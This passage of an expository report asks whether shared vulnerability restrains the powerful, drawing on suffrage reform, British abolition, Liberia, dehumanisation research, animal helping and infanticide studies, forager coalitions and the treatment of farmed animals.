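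Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested whether the threat of revolution led to suffrage reform in two samples of European countries from 1820 to 1938. Because they couldn't measure rulers' fear directly, they used revolutions in neighbouring countries as a sign that the threat had grown. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, published by Democratic Audit, estimates that when one European country had a revolution, the odds of suffrage reform in its neighbours were 75% higher. A country with a 4% chance of reform in an ordinary year would then have a chance of about 7%. The link was stronger for countries close to the revolution in distance or language.

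News of a revolution can also spread ideas. A French pamphlet might convince a Belgian reader that workers deserve the vote without frightening him, and a shared language would help spread both ideas and fear. So the study can't fully separate the effects of fear and persuasion. It is evidence against the theory that countries become democratic as they modernise, which received little support in an earlier version of the paper. Both versions found some evidence that wars led to reform.

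Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, reached a similar conclusion using worldwide data going back to the first representative institutions. His statistics and politicians' own statements both suggested that elites gave the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats. The statements are useful evidence because politicians who want to look generous have little reason to say they acted out of fear, though they might say so to win over colleagues who opposed reform.

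Frightened rulers may respond to threats with repression instead of concessions if they think it will work. Turner's rebellion is one example, and Britain provides another from long before the period that Aidt and Jensen studied. Kaufmann and Pape describe how the French Revolution and the war that followed led the British government to arrest reformers, open private mail and ban meetings of more than fifty people.

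Fear also fails to explain why women got the vote. Przeworski and *Women & the Vote* (Teele, 2020) both attribute it to electoral calculation. Among countries that enfranchised women, 44% did so gradually, after some men already had the vote. In those countries, politicians in competitive elections supported reform if they expected women to vote for their party. A conqueror or colonial power imposed the reform on another 28%, and 15% enfranchised all citizens at once. The rest followed a mixture of these routes, often when they returned to democracy.

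Elites may have had other selfish reasons to widen the vote. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that part of the British elite wanted more voters because politicians would then spend less on favours and more on public goods such as sanitation. *Democratization and the Franchise*, a review of three books on voting rights, finds that most theories don't explain why elites later included women, minorities and the poor. Changed values may have mattered more in some of those later reforms. But the best statistical evidence, which concerns working-class men, suggests that elites shared power mainly when refusing seemed dangerous.

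### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Enslaved Africans could not vote in British elections, and most were thousands of miles away. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic. But Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and for the next sixty years Britain tried to stop other countries from continuing it. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the effort killed about 5,000 British people, mostly through disease, and cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income each year.

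| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Yearly share of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05% |
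| Kaufmann and Pape's total | 1.78% |

The items add up to 1.95%, which exceeds the stated total by the value of the lost exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape may have left those exports out to avoid counting them twice. Either way, almost nine-tenths of the estimate is lost business and higher sugar prices, and the size of that part depends on how much Britain would have earned if it had kept trading in slaves. The government spent only about 0.14% of national income on patrols, diplomacy and compensation, and the compensation went to slaveholders.

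The sacrifice was still real, and many people knew about it. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. When Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slaveholders in 1833, the government expected to raise taxes by 4% for ten years to pay for it. The public's willingness to bear such losses also had limits. British consumers paid about £5 million a year extra for sugar grown without slaves until 1846, when Parliament let slave-grown sugar compete on equal terms.

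The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition served Britain's economic interests because sugar slavery was already in decline. Kaufmann and Pape consider this argument discredited. The British West Indies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805, and that share was still rising. By 1850 it had fallen to 15%. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, also argues that the slave trade did not end on its own. Some economic historians still defend Williams, but his theory does not easily explain why Britain gave up the trade while it was still profitable.

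Later votes in Parliament also suggest that moral conviction mattered. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes Gwee and Tan's study of attempts to end the naval patrols. They found that members voted to keep the patrols mainly because of principled opposition to the slave trade.

It is harder to say how much of that conviction came from a sense of common suffering. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons thought slavery violated a right to liberty that all men shared, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown notes that many people were horrified to learn about the slave trade but did nothing. The British could suffer just as much in 1750 as in 1807, so their vulnerability can't explain the change.

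Abolitionists, however, appealed to shared vulnerability. Their best-known image showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", and they printed diagrams of people packed into the hold of a slave ship. In 1791 and 1792, about 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament, the equivalent of almost a fifth of the country's adult men. Few had anything obvious to gain, so these appeals probably moved many people, though signing a petition takes little effort.

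Kaufmann and Pape attribute the willingness to make large sacrifices mainly to religion. Most of the movement's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. The law barred them from universities and many public offices, and made them pay the Church and marry in its chapels. They compared this treatment to slavery. They also had the same enemies as the enslaved, because colonial governments persecuted Dissenting missionaries and the Church owned two plantations in Barbados. This fits the idea of altruism born of suffering, but attacking slavery was also a way to weaken their own oppressors.

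Kaufmann and Pape think the abolitionists' strongest concern was that God would punish Britain. In the pamphlet that began the mass campaign in 1783, Quakers asked whether so great a wrong could go unpunished, and many people saw the loss of the American colonies that year as a sign of God's anger. Anyone who believed this thought the enslaved had a protector who could retaliate on their behalf, so fear gave Britain a reason for restraint. But speakers often choose the arguments most likely to persuade their listeners, so an abolitionist who warned Parliament about God's anger may have cared more about the people on the slave ships than his speech suggests.

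Kaufmann and Pape also point out that the abolitionists had little respect for African cultures and hoped to turn freed people into pious, obedient workers. This counts against calling them champions of human equality, but they could still have been benevolent, since people can want to help others while being wrong about what is good for them.

The abolitionists also needed political luck. In 1807 many conservatives accepted abolition of the slave trade because it made them look responsive to the public and threatened them less than reforming Parliament would have. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters and often held the balance between the parties. Enslaved people added to the pressure by rebelling in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and the abolitionist Thomas Buxton warned Parliament of civil war in the colonies if slavery continued. Parliament voted to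 end slavery in most of the empire in 1833. The campaign shows that a powerful country can make a large sacrifice for people who can offer it little in return, but the committed minority behind it needed help from politicians with other motives.

### A once-oppressed group in power

The Dissenters' bondage was mild compared with slavery. Liberia is a closer test of whether past suffering makes a powerful group kind. Black Americans, some born free and others freed from slavery, began to settle there in 1822. In their 1847 declaration of independence, they complained that in the United States they had been shut out of government and taxed without their consent. Their constitution banned slavery, and they took in several thousand Africans whom the US navy had freed from slave ships.

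The settlers of Liberia and their descendants, known as Americo-Liberians, were a small minority who governed the indigenous majority. They taxed indigenous people but for a century gave almost none of them the vote. In 1930 a League of Nations commission investigated reports that officials were selling workers abroad.

The commission concluded that soldiers and officials had rounded up men and shipped them to planters on the Spanish island of Fernando Po, who paid for each worker. It found no organised slave markets, but described the methods as "scarcely distinguishable from slave raiding and slave trading." Vice President Allen Yancy was among those responsible. The commission also found that some Americo-Liberians abused the custom of pawning, in which a debtor hands over a person as security. Yancy and President Charles King resigned before the end of the year.

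By 1930 most of these officials knew slavery only through their family history, so the case is better evidence about inherited memory than about personal suffering. European colonies nearby also used forced labour, and the Black American scholar W. E. B. Du Bois objected that the great powers were holding Liberia to a standard they did not meet themselves. The settlers' descendants may have behaved no worse than other rulers in the region, but knowing what slavery had done to their own people did not stop men at the top of the government from profiting from something close to it.

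### Whether cruelty depends on not seeing the victim as human

Many people explain such cruelty by *dehumanisation*, the tendency to regard others as less than human. If they are right, shared vulnerability might still protect the weak, provided the powerful recognised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) describes the philosopher David Livingstone Smith's version of this explanation. He thinks people are automatically inhibited from killing other humans, and that believing a group to be subhuman on the inside can stop this inhibition. He suggests that the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler favoured gas chambers partly because they spared the killers from facing their victims.

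The philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologists Paul Bloom and Harriet Over argue that perpetrators often see their victims as human and harm them for that reason. Over points out that Nazi propaganda, sometimes in the same text, called Jews parasites and worms but also swindlers and traitors, which only humans can be. Propagandists described their targets as cunning and spiteful, and people who believed this had a motive to attack them. The Hedgehog Review (2021) quotes Manne's complaint that theorists exaggerate how far recognising other people as human disposes us "to treat others decently."

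The way perpetrators treat their victims is further evidence for this view, because some kinds of cruelty depend on the perpetrator knowing that the victim can suffer. As Over notes, nobody would kill a rat in public to warn other rats, or make a rat watch others die. Likewise, Jefferson's plan to sell Cary could frighten the other boys only if they understood what had happened to him. Humiliation also requires a victim who can feel ashamed.

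Defenders of the dehumanisation theory have several replies. Smith accepts that perpetrators recognise their victims as human, but thinks they also hold the contradictory belief that the victims are subhuman. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, accuse Over of attacking an "unrecognizable straw man", because most psychologists think dehumanisation is a matter of degree. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, also think she exaggerates what researchers claim, though they welcome some of her questions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*, a third group of researchers accepts Over's points but says they show only that dehumanisation happens under some conditions and not others.

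These replies make the theory more plausible but also harder to test. If an enemy can seem human in his cunning and less than human in his morals, almost any insult could count as dehumanisation. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) reports six studies of this problem. Participants recommended harsher punishments for criminals to whom they attributed fewer human traits, but apparently because they thought the criminals had bad characters, not because they thought them less human. *Dehumanization after all*, a reply to an earlier paper by Over and her colleagues, points out that most research on dehumanisation had already taken account of the difference between good and bad traits.

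*Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) counted words about feeling, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and words about thinking and planning in passages that referred to Jews in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. Words about feeling became less common in the years before the mass killing began in July 1941. Words about thinking and planning showed no clear trend before then but became more common afterwards.

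If these results hold up, both sides may be partly right, since the propagandists paid less attention to their victims' pain while stressing their ability to scheme. But only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and most of the missing months came before the killing began. Writers can also leave out pain they know about. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* discusses the work of the sociologist Aliza Luft, who argues that dehumanising language sometimes follows violence, because killers use it to justify what they have done and ease their guilt.

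Much of this dispute is about what it means to see someone as human. For this report, it matters more whether the powerful know that the weak can suffer. Someone who compares a person to a dog still knows that a dog feels pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher de Ruiter's theory that perpetrators know their victims have feelings but don't treat those feelings as a reason against hurting them. This fits many slaveholders better than Smith's theory does. Ruffin was a little different, because he admitted that Lydia's suffering was a reason against hurting her but decided that preserving slavery mattered more.

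People may still play down suffering when they profit from it. Over cites experiments by Rai, Valdesolo and Graham in which participants more willing to endorse sweatshop labour tended to attribute fewer feelings, including pain, to the workers. The same researchers found that thinking about a potential target's mind increased violence that people saw as morally justified, presumably because punishment makes sense only if the target can understand and feel it. Reminding the powerful that the weak can suffer might therefore help workers whose employers prefer not to think about them, but it could endanger a group that the powerful already hate. Over warns that campaigns to humanise such groups may backfire by drawing attention to the malice others see in them.

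## Care and domination among other animals

Strong animals also kill some weaker animals and help others, though they lack the laws and theories that slaveholders used to justify what they did. Members of a species can suffer in much the same ways, so shared vulnerability can't explain why a strong animal spares one weaker member of its species and attacks another. The difference must come from something else, such as kinship, familiarity or the risk of a fight.

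### Rats and trapped companions

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which they had shut inside a small container. Only the free rat could open the door, which took some force to tip over. The researchers repeated this once a day for twelve days without training the rats. By the end, 23 of 30 free rats were regularly opening the door within minutes. Only 5 of 40 did so when the container was empty or held a toy rat, or when the cagemate was already free behind a screen.

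In a second test, the door let the trapped rat out into a separate arena, where the free rat couldn't join it. Nine rats that had already learned to open the door kept doing so for a cagemate, but eventually stopped when the container was empty. In a third test, the arena also held a container with five chocolate chips. The free rats opened both containers about equally quickly and left some chips to the cagemate, eating 3.5 on average, compared with 4.8 for rats without a companion. The sacrifice was small, and the free rats may have failed to eat the chips before their cagemates reached them.

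Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that rats free trapped cagemates to end distress, which could be the cagemate's or their own. Batson solved the same problem in studies of human helpers by letting some of them leave. In 2019, Carvalheiro and colleagues similarly gave free rats a dark compartment to hide in. All but one of the rats with this compartment still learned to open the door, but they took longer than rats without it.

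A wish for company might explain the rescues too. In later experiments, rats learned to release a companion into a separate space only if they had first released one into their own. Trapped rats often went back into the container after getting out, and experienced rats kept working the door even when this freed no one. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues found that rats preferred releasing a rat standing in water to releasing one on dry ground, but attributed this to the company gained and the appeal of being near a pool. Heslin and Brown (2021) found no preference for helping when rats could get company another way. These results make company at least as good an explanation as compassion. Rescue is also weak evidence of fellow feeling because, as *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* points out, ants behave in much the same way, digging and biting at whatever is trapping a nestmate.

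Rats don't help every rat in distress. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) tested white rats with trapped rats of their own strain and of a black-and-white strain.

| Whom the free white rat had lived with | Trapped rat | Free rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| White rats | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| White rats | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
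| White rats | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
| A black-and-white rat | That same rat | 5 of 7 |
| A black-and-white rat, earlier | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Only black-and-white rats, from birth | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Only black-and-white rats, from birth | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

The groups were small, but the pattern is clear. Living with one black-and-white rat for two weeks led most white rats to help strangers of that strain. White rats raised without others of their own strain mostly ignored trapped white rats. Resemblance mattered little to these rats unless they had lived with a rat of that strain, whereas Aristotle thought we pity those who resemble us.

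*In search of prosociality in rodents* found that strain or familiarity affected prosocial behaviour in four of the seven studies that tested for it. In one of these, adult rats favoured their own group but adolescents did not.

### Food, comfort and adoption among primates

In the 1990s, the primatologist Frans de Waal studied sharing among brown capuchin monkeys by placing two on opposite sides of a mesh. In experiments he published in 2000, one monkey received pieces of apple for twenty minutes, and then the other received pieces of carrot. The monkey with the food could have eaten it out of its partner's reach, but capuchins often let the partner take some through the mesh. *Reciprocity* also describes them handing food over or dropping it close to the partner.

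De Waal tested sixteen pairs of female monkeys six times each. When the first monkey shared more than usual, the second tended to share more too, so the results did not just reflect some pairs getting on better than others. Each monkey had complete control over the food for a while but would soon be asking the other for some, so the arrangement looks more like the herders' partnerships than like one-sided power.

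Capuchins may also respond to need. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* reports an experiment by Hattori and colleagues in which capuchins shared less food with a partner they had just seen eating. But a partner that has just eaten may also show less interest in the food, and the monkey with the food could be responding to that without knowing whether its partner is hungry.

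Apes seldom give food away. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, when chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans share food, they actively hand it over only about 1 to 4% of the time and otherwise mostly let others take it. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* (Benozio, House and Tomasello, 2023) also reports no spontaneous exchange of food, but apes did return food to a partner they believed had given them some on purpose.

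In a recent experiment in Uganda, a chimpanzee could pull a rope to take a tray of pineapple away from another that was eating from it, according to Primatology.net's *Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers* (2026). Chimpanzees usually stole even from friends, though the two rates in that title imply that friendship prevented about one theft in eight. Qué!'s *Los chimpancés roban menos comida a sus amigos* (2026) puts the sample at 26 chimpanzees. A chimpanzee might spare a friend out of affection or to avoid losing a useful ally, and the theft rates don't show which.

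Chimpanzees also comfort one another. After a fight, a bystander may embrace or groom the victim. Romero, Castellanos and de Waal found in 2010 that bystanders did this most for relatives and close companions. Koski and Sterck proposed in 2009 that bystanders do it to protect themselves, because the victim might otherwise attack them. Comforting others can benefit the one who does it. Scimex's *Hugs may be an ancient tool for social harmony, ape study shows* reports that chimpanzees and bonobos that touched each other reassuringly before a meal were more likely to eat side by side without fighting.

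Other kinds of care are harder to explain by self-interest. *Self-directed and prosocial wound care, snare removal, and hygiene behaviors* (Carvalho, 2025) describes chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest licking other chimpanzees' wounds, putting chewed plants on them and, in one newly reported case, removing a snare. Some of the chimpanzees they helped were not relatives. These are a few cases from more than thirty years of observation, so they don't show that wounded chimpanzees usually get help.

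Adoption is a much greater burden on the adopter. In 2010 Christophe Boesch and colleagues described eighteen adoptions of orphaned chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, some lasting for years. Males carried out half of them, and only one of these males was the orphan's father. The researchers suggested that constant danger from leopards had made the group unusually supportive. If so, shared exposure to danger led to care, though the leopards also gave every adult a reason to want more companions.

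### Killing infants and rivals

Every adult male mammal was once an infant, about as powerless as an animal can be. Lukas and Huchard, in *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies* (2014), compared 260 well-studied mammal species and found that males kill infants in 119 of them. This count includes any species in which males do this at all, and doesn't measure how often.

The usual explanation for males killing infants is that a nursing mother is slow to conceive again, so a male that kills another male's infant can father her next one sooner. Males do tend to kill unrelated infants, and they often mate with the mother afterwards. Killing an infant gains a male little if females can breed only once a year, in a fixed season. Consistent with this, Lukas and Huchard found infanticide in 28% of species that breed once a year and 76% of the others.

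Infanticide was also more common in species whose males and females live together in stable groups (66%) than in species that live alone (40%) or in pairs (18%). In species with infanticide, the top male typically fathered 67% of the young, compared with 35% in species without it. He also held his position for only about half as long, relative to the time between a female's births. Few species without infanticide had data on this, but the pattern suggests that insecurity can make a dominant male more dangerous, because he has little time to breed before a rival replaces him.

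Females can protect their infants by mating with several males, so that no male can rule out being the father. Lukas and Huchard used testis size as a sign of such mating, because males need to produce more sperm to compete when females have several mates. They found that infanticide tended to disappear in lineages whose males had evolved large testes. The infants were as weak as before, but a male who killed one now risked killing his own offspring.

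Females kill infants too. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog* cites a later comparison by Lukas and Huchard that found infanticide by females in 89 of 289 species. The killing probably leaves more food or space for the killer's own young. Living among close relatives did not necessarily prevent it.

The same interest in breeding can make an animal kind. Beissinger and Berg (2024), in *Eviction-driven infanticide and sexually selected adoption and infanticide in a neotropical parrot*, studied small parrots in Venezuela. When a parent died, the surviving bird's new partner adopted the chicks about as often as it killed them. Males that adopted nested with the widow and began breeding earlier than their competitors.

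Adult chimpanzees also kill one another. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, collected records of 18 chimpanzee communities that researchers had watched for a combined 426 years. They counted 152 killings, of which researchers saw 58, inferred 41 from strong evidence and suspected the rest. That is about one killing for every three years of observation. In 92 years of watching four bonobo communities, researchers suspected a single killing.

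Males made up 92% of the attackers. Of the victims whose deaths researchers had seen or inferred, 63% belonged to another community, even though chimpanzees meet outsiders far less often than members of their own community. In attacks between communities, attackers typically outnumbered defenders eight to one. Chimpanzees therefore seem to kill mostly when their victims can do little to hurt them, as the argument from mutual threat predicts. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* suggests that killings are rarer in some western populations partly because plentiful food lets the chimpanzees there travel in larger parties, so neighbouring groups are more evenly matched when they meet.

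Wilson and colleagues found more killings where communities had more males and higher population density, but no clear effect of human disturbance. A commentary from ProSocial World counters that farming, poaching and habitat loss affect each population in ways that are hard to capture in a few ratings. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* describes a community in Gabon that killed outsiders unusually often despite having only seven or eight adult males. These objections weaken the statistical predictors more than the finding that attackers outnumbered their victims, which held regardless of what had brought them into conflict.

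Two weeks in a shared cage made rats willing to help a stranger, but even years of companionship do not guarantee safety once a group splits. Sandel, He and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*, followed the Ngogo community in Uganda as it split in two between 2015 and 2018. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* gives the new groups' sizes as 83 and 107. Over the next seven years, members of the smaller group killed at least seven adult males and seventeen infants of the larger one. Many males in the two groups had grown up together and defended the same territory before the split.

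Such killing can benefit the attackers' group. The Ngogo chimpanzees took over new territory after an earlier series of attacks on their neighbours. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that their females then had more infants and that more of those infants survived.

### Why parents serve their young

Parental care is the clearest case of strong animals serving helpless ones. A mother mammal feeds and guards an infant that can neither threaten her nor pay her back, sometimes for years. The biologist William Hamilton explained in 1964 how such behaviour can evolve. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread, because the relatives may carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule gives the condition:

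*rb* > *c*

Here *r* is relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative shares a given gene with the helper through recent common descent. *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up. Between a mother and her infant, *r* is 0.5. Suppose another season of care lets the infant have 2 more offspring in its lifetime but leaves the mother with 0.6 fewer on average. Then *rb* is 1, which is more than 0.6, so the tendency to give this care will spread.

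The same help given to a half-sibling, for which *r* is 0.25, would return only 0.5 and would not spread by this route. For an unrelated infant the return would be zero, however much the infant needed help. The rule even favours a mother abandoning her own infant if it is so sickly that care would add only 1 offspring, because *rb* then falls to 0.5.

The rule has no term for the mother's own capacity to suffer. The infant's need matters because it affects how much good her help can do. Her vulnerability to predators or hunger could matter only by raising *c*, which would count against caring for the infant. If guarding the infant put her in so much danger that *c* rose to 1.2, the care in the first example would no longer spread.

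Hamilton's rule explains why care evolved but doesn't describe what a mother feels. She can be devoted to her infant for its own sake, which would make her care benevolence and not just restraint. Her feelings may also be how evolution linked her welfare to the infant's. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues note that empathy in mammals evolved in the context of parental care, since mothers had to understand and respond to their young. On that account, a mother's ability to feel distress helps explain her conduct, but only because kinship directed it towards her infant. The ability is probably not enough by itself, since a male that kills another male's infant can presumably feel distress too.

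Kinship may also explain why familiarity matters so much to rats. In the wild, a rat usually grows up with its relatives, so helping familiar animals mostly helps kin. The fostered rats applied the same habit to another strain.

### Coalitions of the weak

Even without affection from stronger animals, weaker ones can sometimes protect themselves by acting together. Bonobo females are smaller than males, yet Martin Surbeck and colleagues reported in 2025 that females won about 61% of conflicts with males in six wild communities. Females won more often where they formed coalitions more often, and these coalitions usually targeted males.

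The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought human foragers had carried this much further. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argued that people inherited from their ape ancestors both a wish to dominate others and a dislike of being dominated. In small nomadic bands, those who would otherwise be subordinates join together to stop anyone from ruling them, which Boehm called a *reverse dominance hierarchy*. They begin by mocking a man who boasts or gives orders. If he persists, they ignore him, move away or expel him, and as a last resort they kill him. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded how a !Kung community in southern Africa ambushed a man who had killed three people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, then men and women stabbed his body with spears so that everyone shared the responsibility.

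Weapons make such coalitions more effective, because a weak person with a poisoned arrow can kill a strong one from a distance. Boehm's account resembles Hobbes's observation about plots and alliances, except that the bands have no sovereign. It explains restraint without assuming that the strong care about anyone. The coalition also protects only those it counts as members. Boehm acknowledged that equality among the men of a band did not always extend to women. Chimpanzees use the same ability to form coalitions when eight of them attack one outsider.

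Critics have questioned how much the coalitions explain. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten argued in 1994 that each forager resists being dominated and guards his own fair share of food, so equality need not depend on the group acting together. James Woodburn had pointed out in 1982 that in the most equal societies, people can find food without anyone's permission and leave companions they dislike. This freedom makes them harder to exploit, even when they have no allies.

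Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that anthropologists have relied too heavily on recent nomadic bands as a guide to the distant past, and that some foragers back then may have lived in large, settled and unequal communities. The historical peoples of North America's Pacific Northwest Coast show that foraging alone does not produce equality. They lived largely on salmon, which they caught in great numbers and stored for the winter, and their chiefs inherited their rank and kept slaves.

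## How humans treat animals

Coalitions protect only those who can form them. Hens and cattle can suffer, but they can't unite against their keepers, bargain with them or describe what they feel. Their only protection is the "gentle usage" that Hume thought people owed to powerless creatures. That standard may allow people to kill animals for food, but it is hard to see how it could allow severe pain that people could cheaply prevent.

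### How many animals people kill

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, nearly eleven for every person, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. The total rose 1.85% in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. Most of the animals were chickens, followed by ducks at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

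Governments record fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate their number. A tonne could be 50,000 fish of 20 grams each or 500 fish of two kilograms each, so the totals depend heavily on assumptions about size. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of farmed fish killed in 2019 at 124 billion, with a range from 78 to 171 billion, which was nine times the number in 1990. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) estimates that people caught 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year on average between 2000 and 2019. More than a quarter of these were anchoveta, a small fish that mostly becomes feed for other animals.

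The share of farmed animals kept in intensive farms is less certain. Anthis and Anthis (2019), in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, put it at 74% of land animals and nearly all fish, but warned that the land animal figure relies on a source with unclear methods and that data on fish farms are limited. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* puts the share at 94% for land animals and fish combined. These estimates count animals alive at one time. Intensively farmed chickens live only a few weeks, so they probably make up a larger share of the animals people slaughter than of those alive at one time.

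According to Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* (2025), U.S. farmers cut off the tails of almost all pigs and part of the beaks of almost all laying chicks. They also castrate about 97% of male beef cattle, typically without pain relief, and keep about 60% of laying hens in battery cages. Farmers who kill animals for food may still treat them gently, but castrating them without pain relief when painkillers are available is not gentle.

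Most Americans seem to agree. In the same survey, 71% to 85% of adults said each standard practice it described was unacceptable, with battery cages the least popular. Faunalytics supports animal advocates and designed the survey to help them in court, so the wording may have influenced some answers. Still, no more than 16% found any one practice acceptable.

### What people know about animal pain

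Ignorance of animal suffering is a poor explanation for why people treat land animals this way. In June 2021 the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,963 people in the United Kingdom and weighted their answers to match the national population.

| Animal | Agree that it can feel pain | Agree that, if it can, we should take that into consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 99% | 96% |
| Pigs | 99% | 95% |
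| Cows | 98% | 95% |
| Chickens | 98% | 94% |
| Lobsters | 83% | 78% |
| Fish | 77% | 80% |
| Shrimp | 62% | 67% |

Before weighting, about 98% of the sample agreed that chickens can feel pain, and 84% had eaten chicken in the previous three months, so at least four in five did both. Ignorance may explain more of how people treat fish than how they treat chickens, since nearly a quarter of respondents did not agree that fish feel pain.

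Similar beliefs are common elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, a funder of animal welfare work, cites a 2018 survey in which 62 to 79% of Americans, Brazilians, Indians and Russians agreed that animals used for food feel pain about as much as humans do. People can easily agree with this without thinking about any particular animal, but they can't then claim they didn't know that these animals feel pain.

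In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. The declaration states that there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. It adds that it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect an animal.

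Some laws also recognise that animals are sentient, but they don't require people to spare them. The European Union's treaties require governments to pay full regard to animals' welfare while respecting religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and their close relatives. It created a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy affects animals. Ministers have to respond to its reports, but they can keep the policy.

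### The meat paradox

Psychologists use the term *meat paradox* for the conflict between caring about animals and eating them. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues hypothesized that people ease this conflict by telling themselves that the animals they eat have less of a mind.

In the first study, Australian students rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, including pain, fear, memory and planning. The 63 students who ate meat gave lower ratings to the animals they were more willing to eat (a correlation of −.42). This could mean that people play down the minds of animals they eat, or that they avoid eating animals they already think are clever.

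In a second study, 66 meat-eaters saw pictures of a cow and a lamb standing in grass. The researchers said the first animal would move to another paddock to graze, and the second would go to an abattoir and then to supermarkets as meat. Participants rated each animal's mental capacities from 1 to 7, giving the grazing animal an average of 4.30 and the other 4.08. But everyone rated the grazing animal first, so the second rating might have been lower just because people were repeating the task.

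The third study helps rule this out. After rating a cow or a sheep, 120 students wrote an essay about how meat gets from the farm to the supermarket, with food in front of them. Half expected to taste roast beef or lamb afterwards, and half expected apples. They then rated the other animal. The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat but hardly changed among those expecting apples (4.40 to 4.38). Students whose ratings fell further also reported slightly fewer unpleasant feelings.

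In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat-eaters and got similar results. Participants rated the animal bound for the slaughterhouse 0.30 standard deviations lower, compared with 0.40 in the original. If these differences follow a bell curve, about 62% of participants gave that animal the lower rating, compared with 50% expected by chance. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the third study, which is the best evidence that wanting to eat meat causes the change.

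The link between eating an animal and doubting its mind may also depend on which animals researchers choose. In a peer review published with Chambers's *Confirmatory evidence that the denial of animal minds explains the "meat paradox"* (2024), Florian Lange asks whether the correlation would hold for a list of thirty invertebrates, and cites an earlier study by Possidónio and colleagues that found no such link. Evidence from whole countries is also mixed. Faunalytics' *Global Attitudes Towards Animal Welfare* describes a study in which people felt about as connected to goats and pigs in countries that eat them as in countries that don't.

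Even if the effect is real, it is too small to explain why people eat meat. The ratings fell by about a quarter of a point, and they combined pain with capacities such as planning and imagination, so the participants may not have doubted the animal's pain at all. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010), people ate either dried beef or dried nuts. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals and gave a cow a lower moral status, but eating beef affected their beliefs about the cow's capacity to suffer only indirectly. Like some of the slaveholders, they could apparently become less concerned about suffering without denying that it occurred.

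Bastian and colleagues acknowledge that many people don't feel this conflict every time they eat steak, and suggest that repeated experience of it may change how people habitually see the animals they eat. If so, the experiments measure how people react when reminded of something they usually don't think about. People who grew up eating meat may never have needed to justify it to themselves.

### Shared susceptibility or visible likeness

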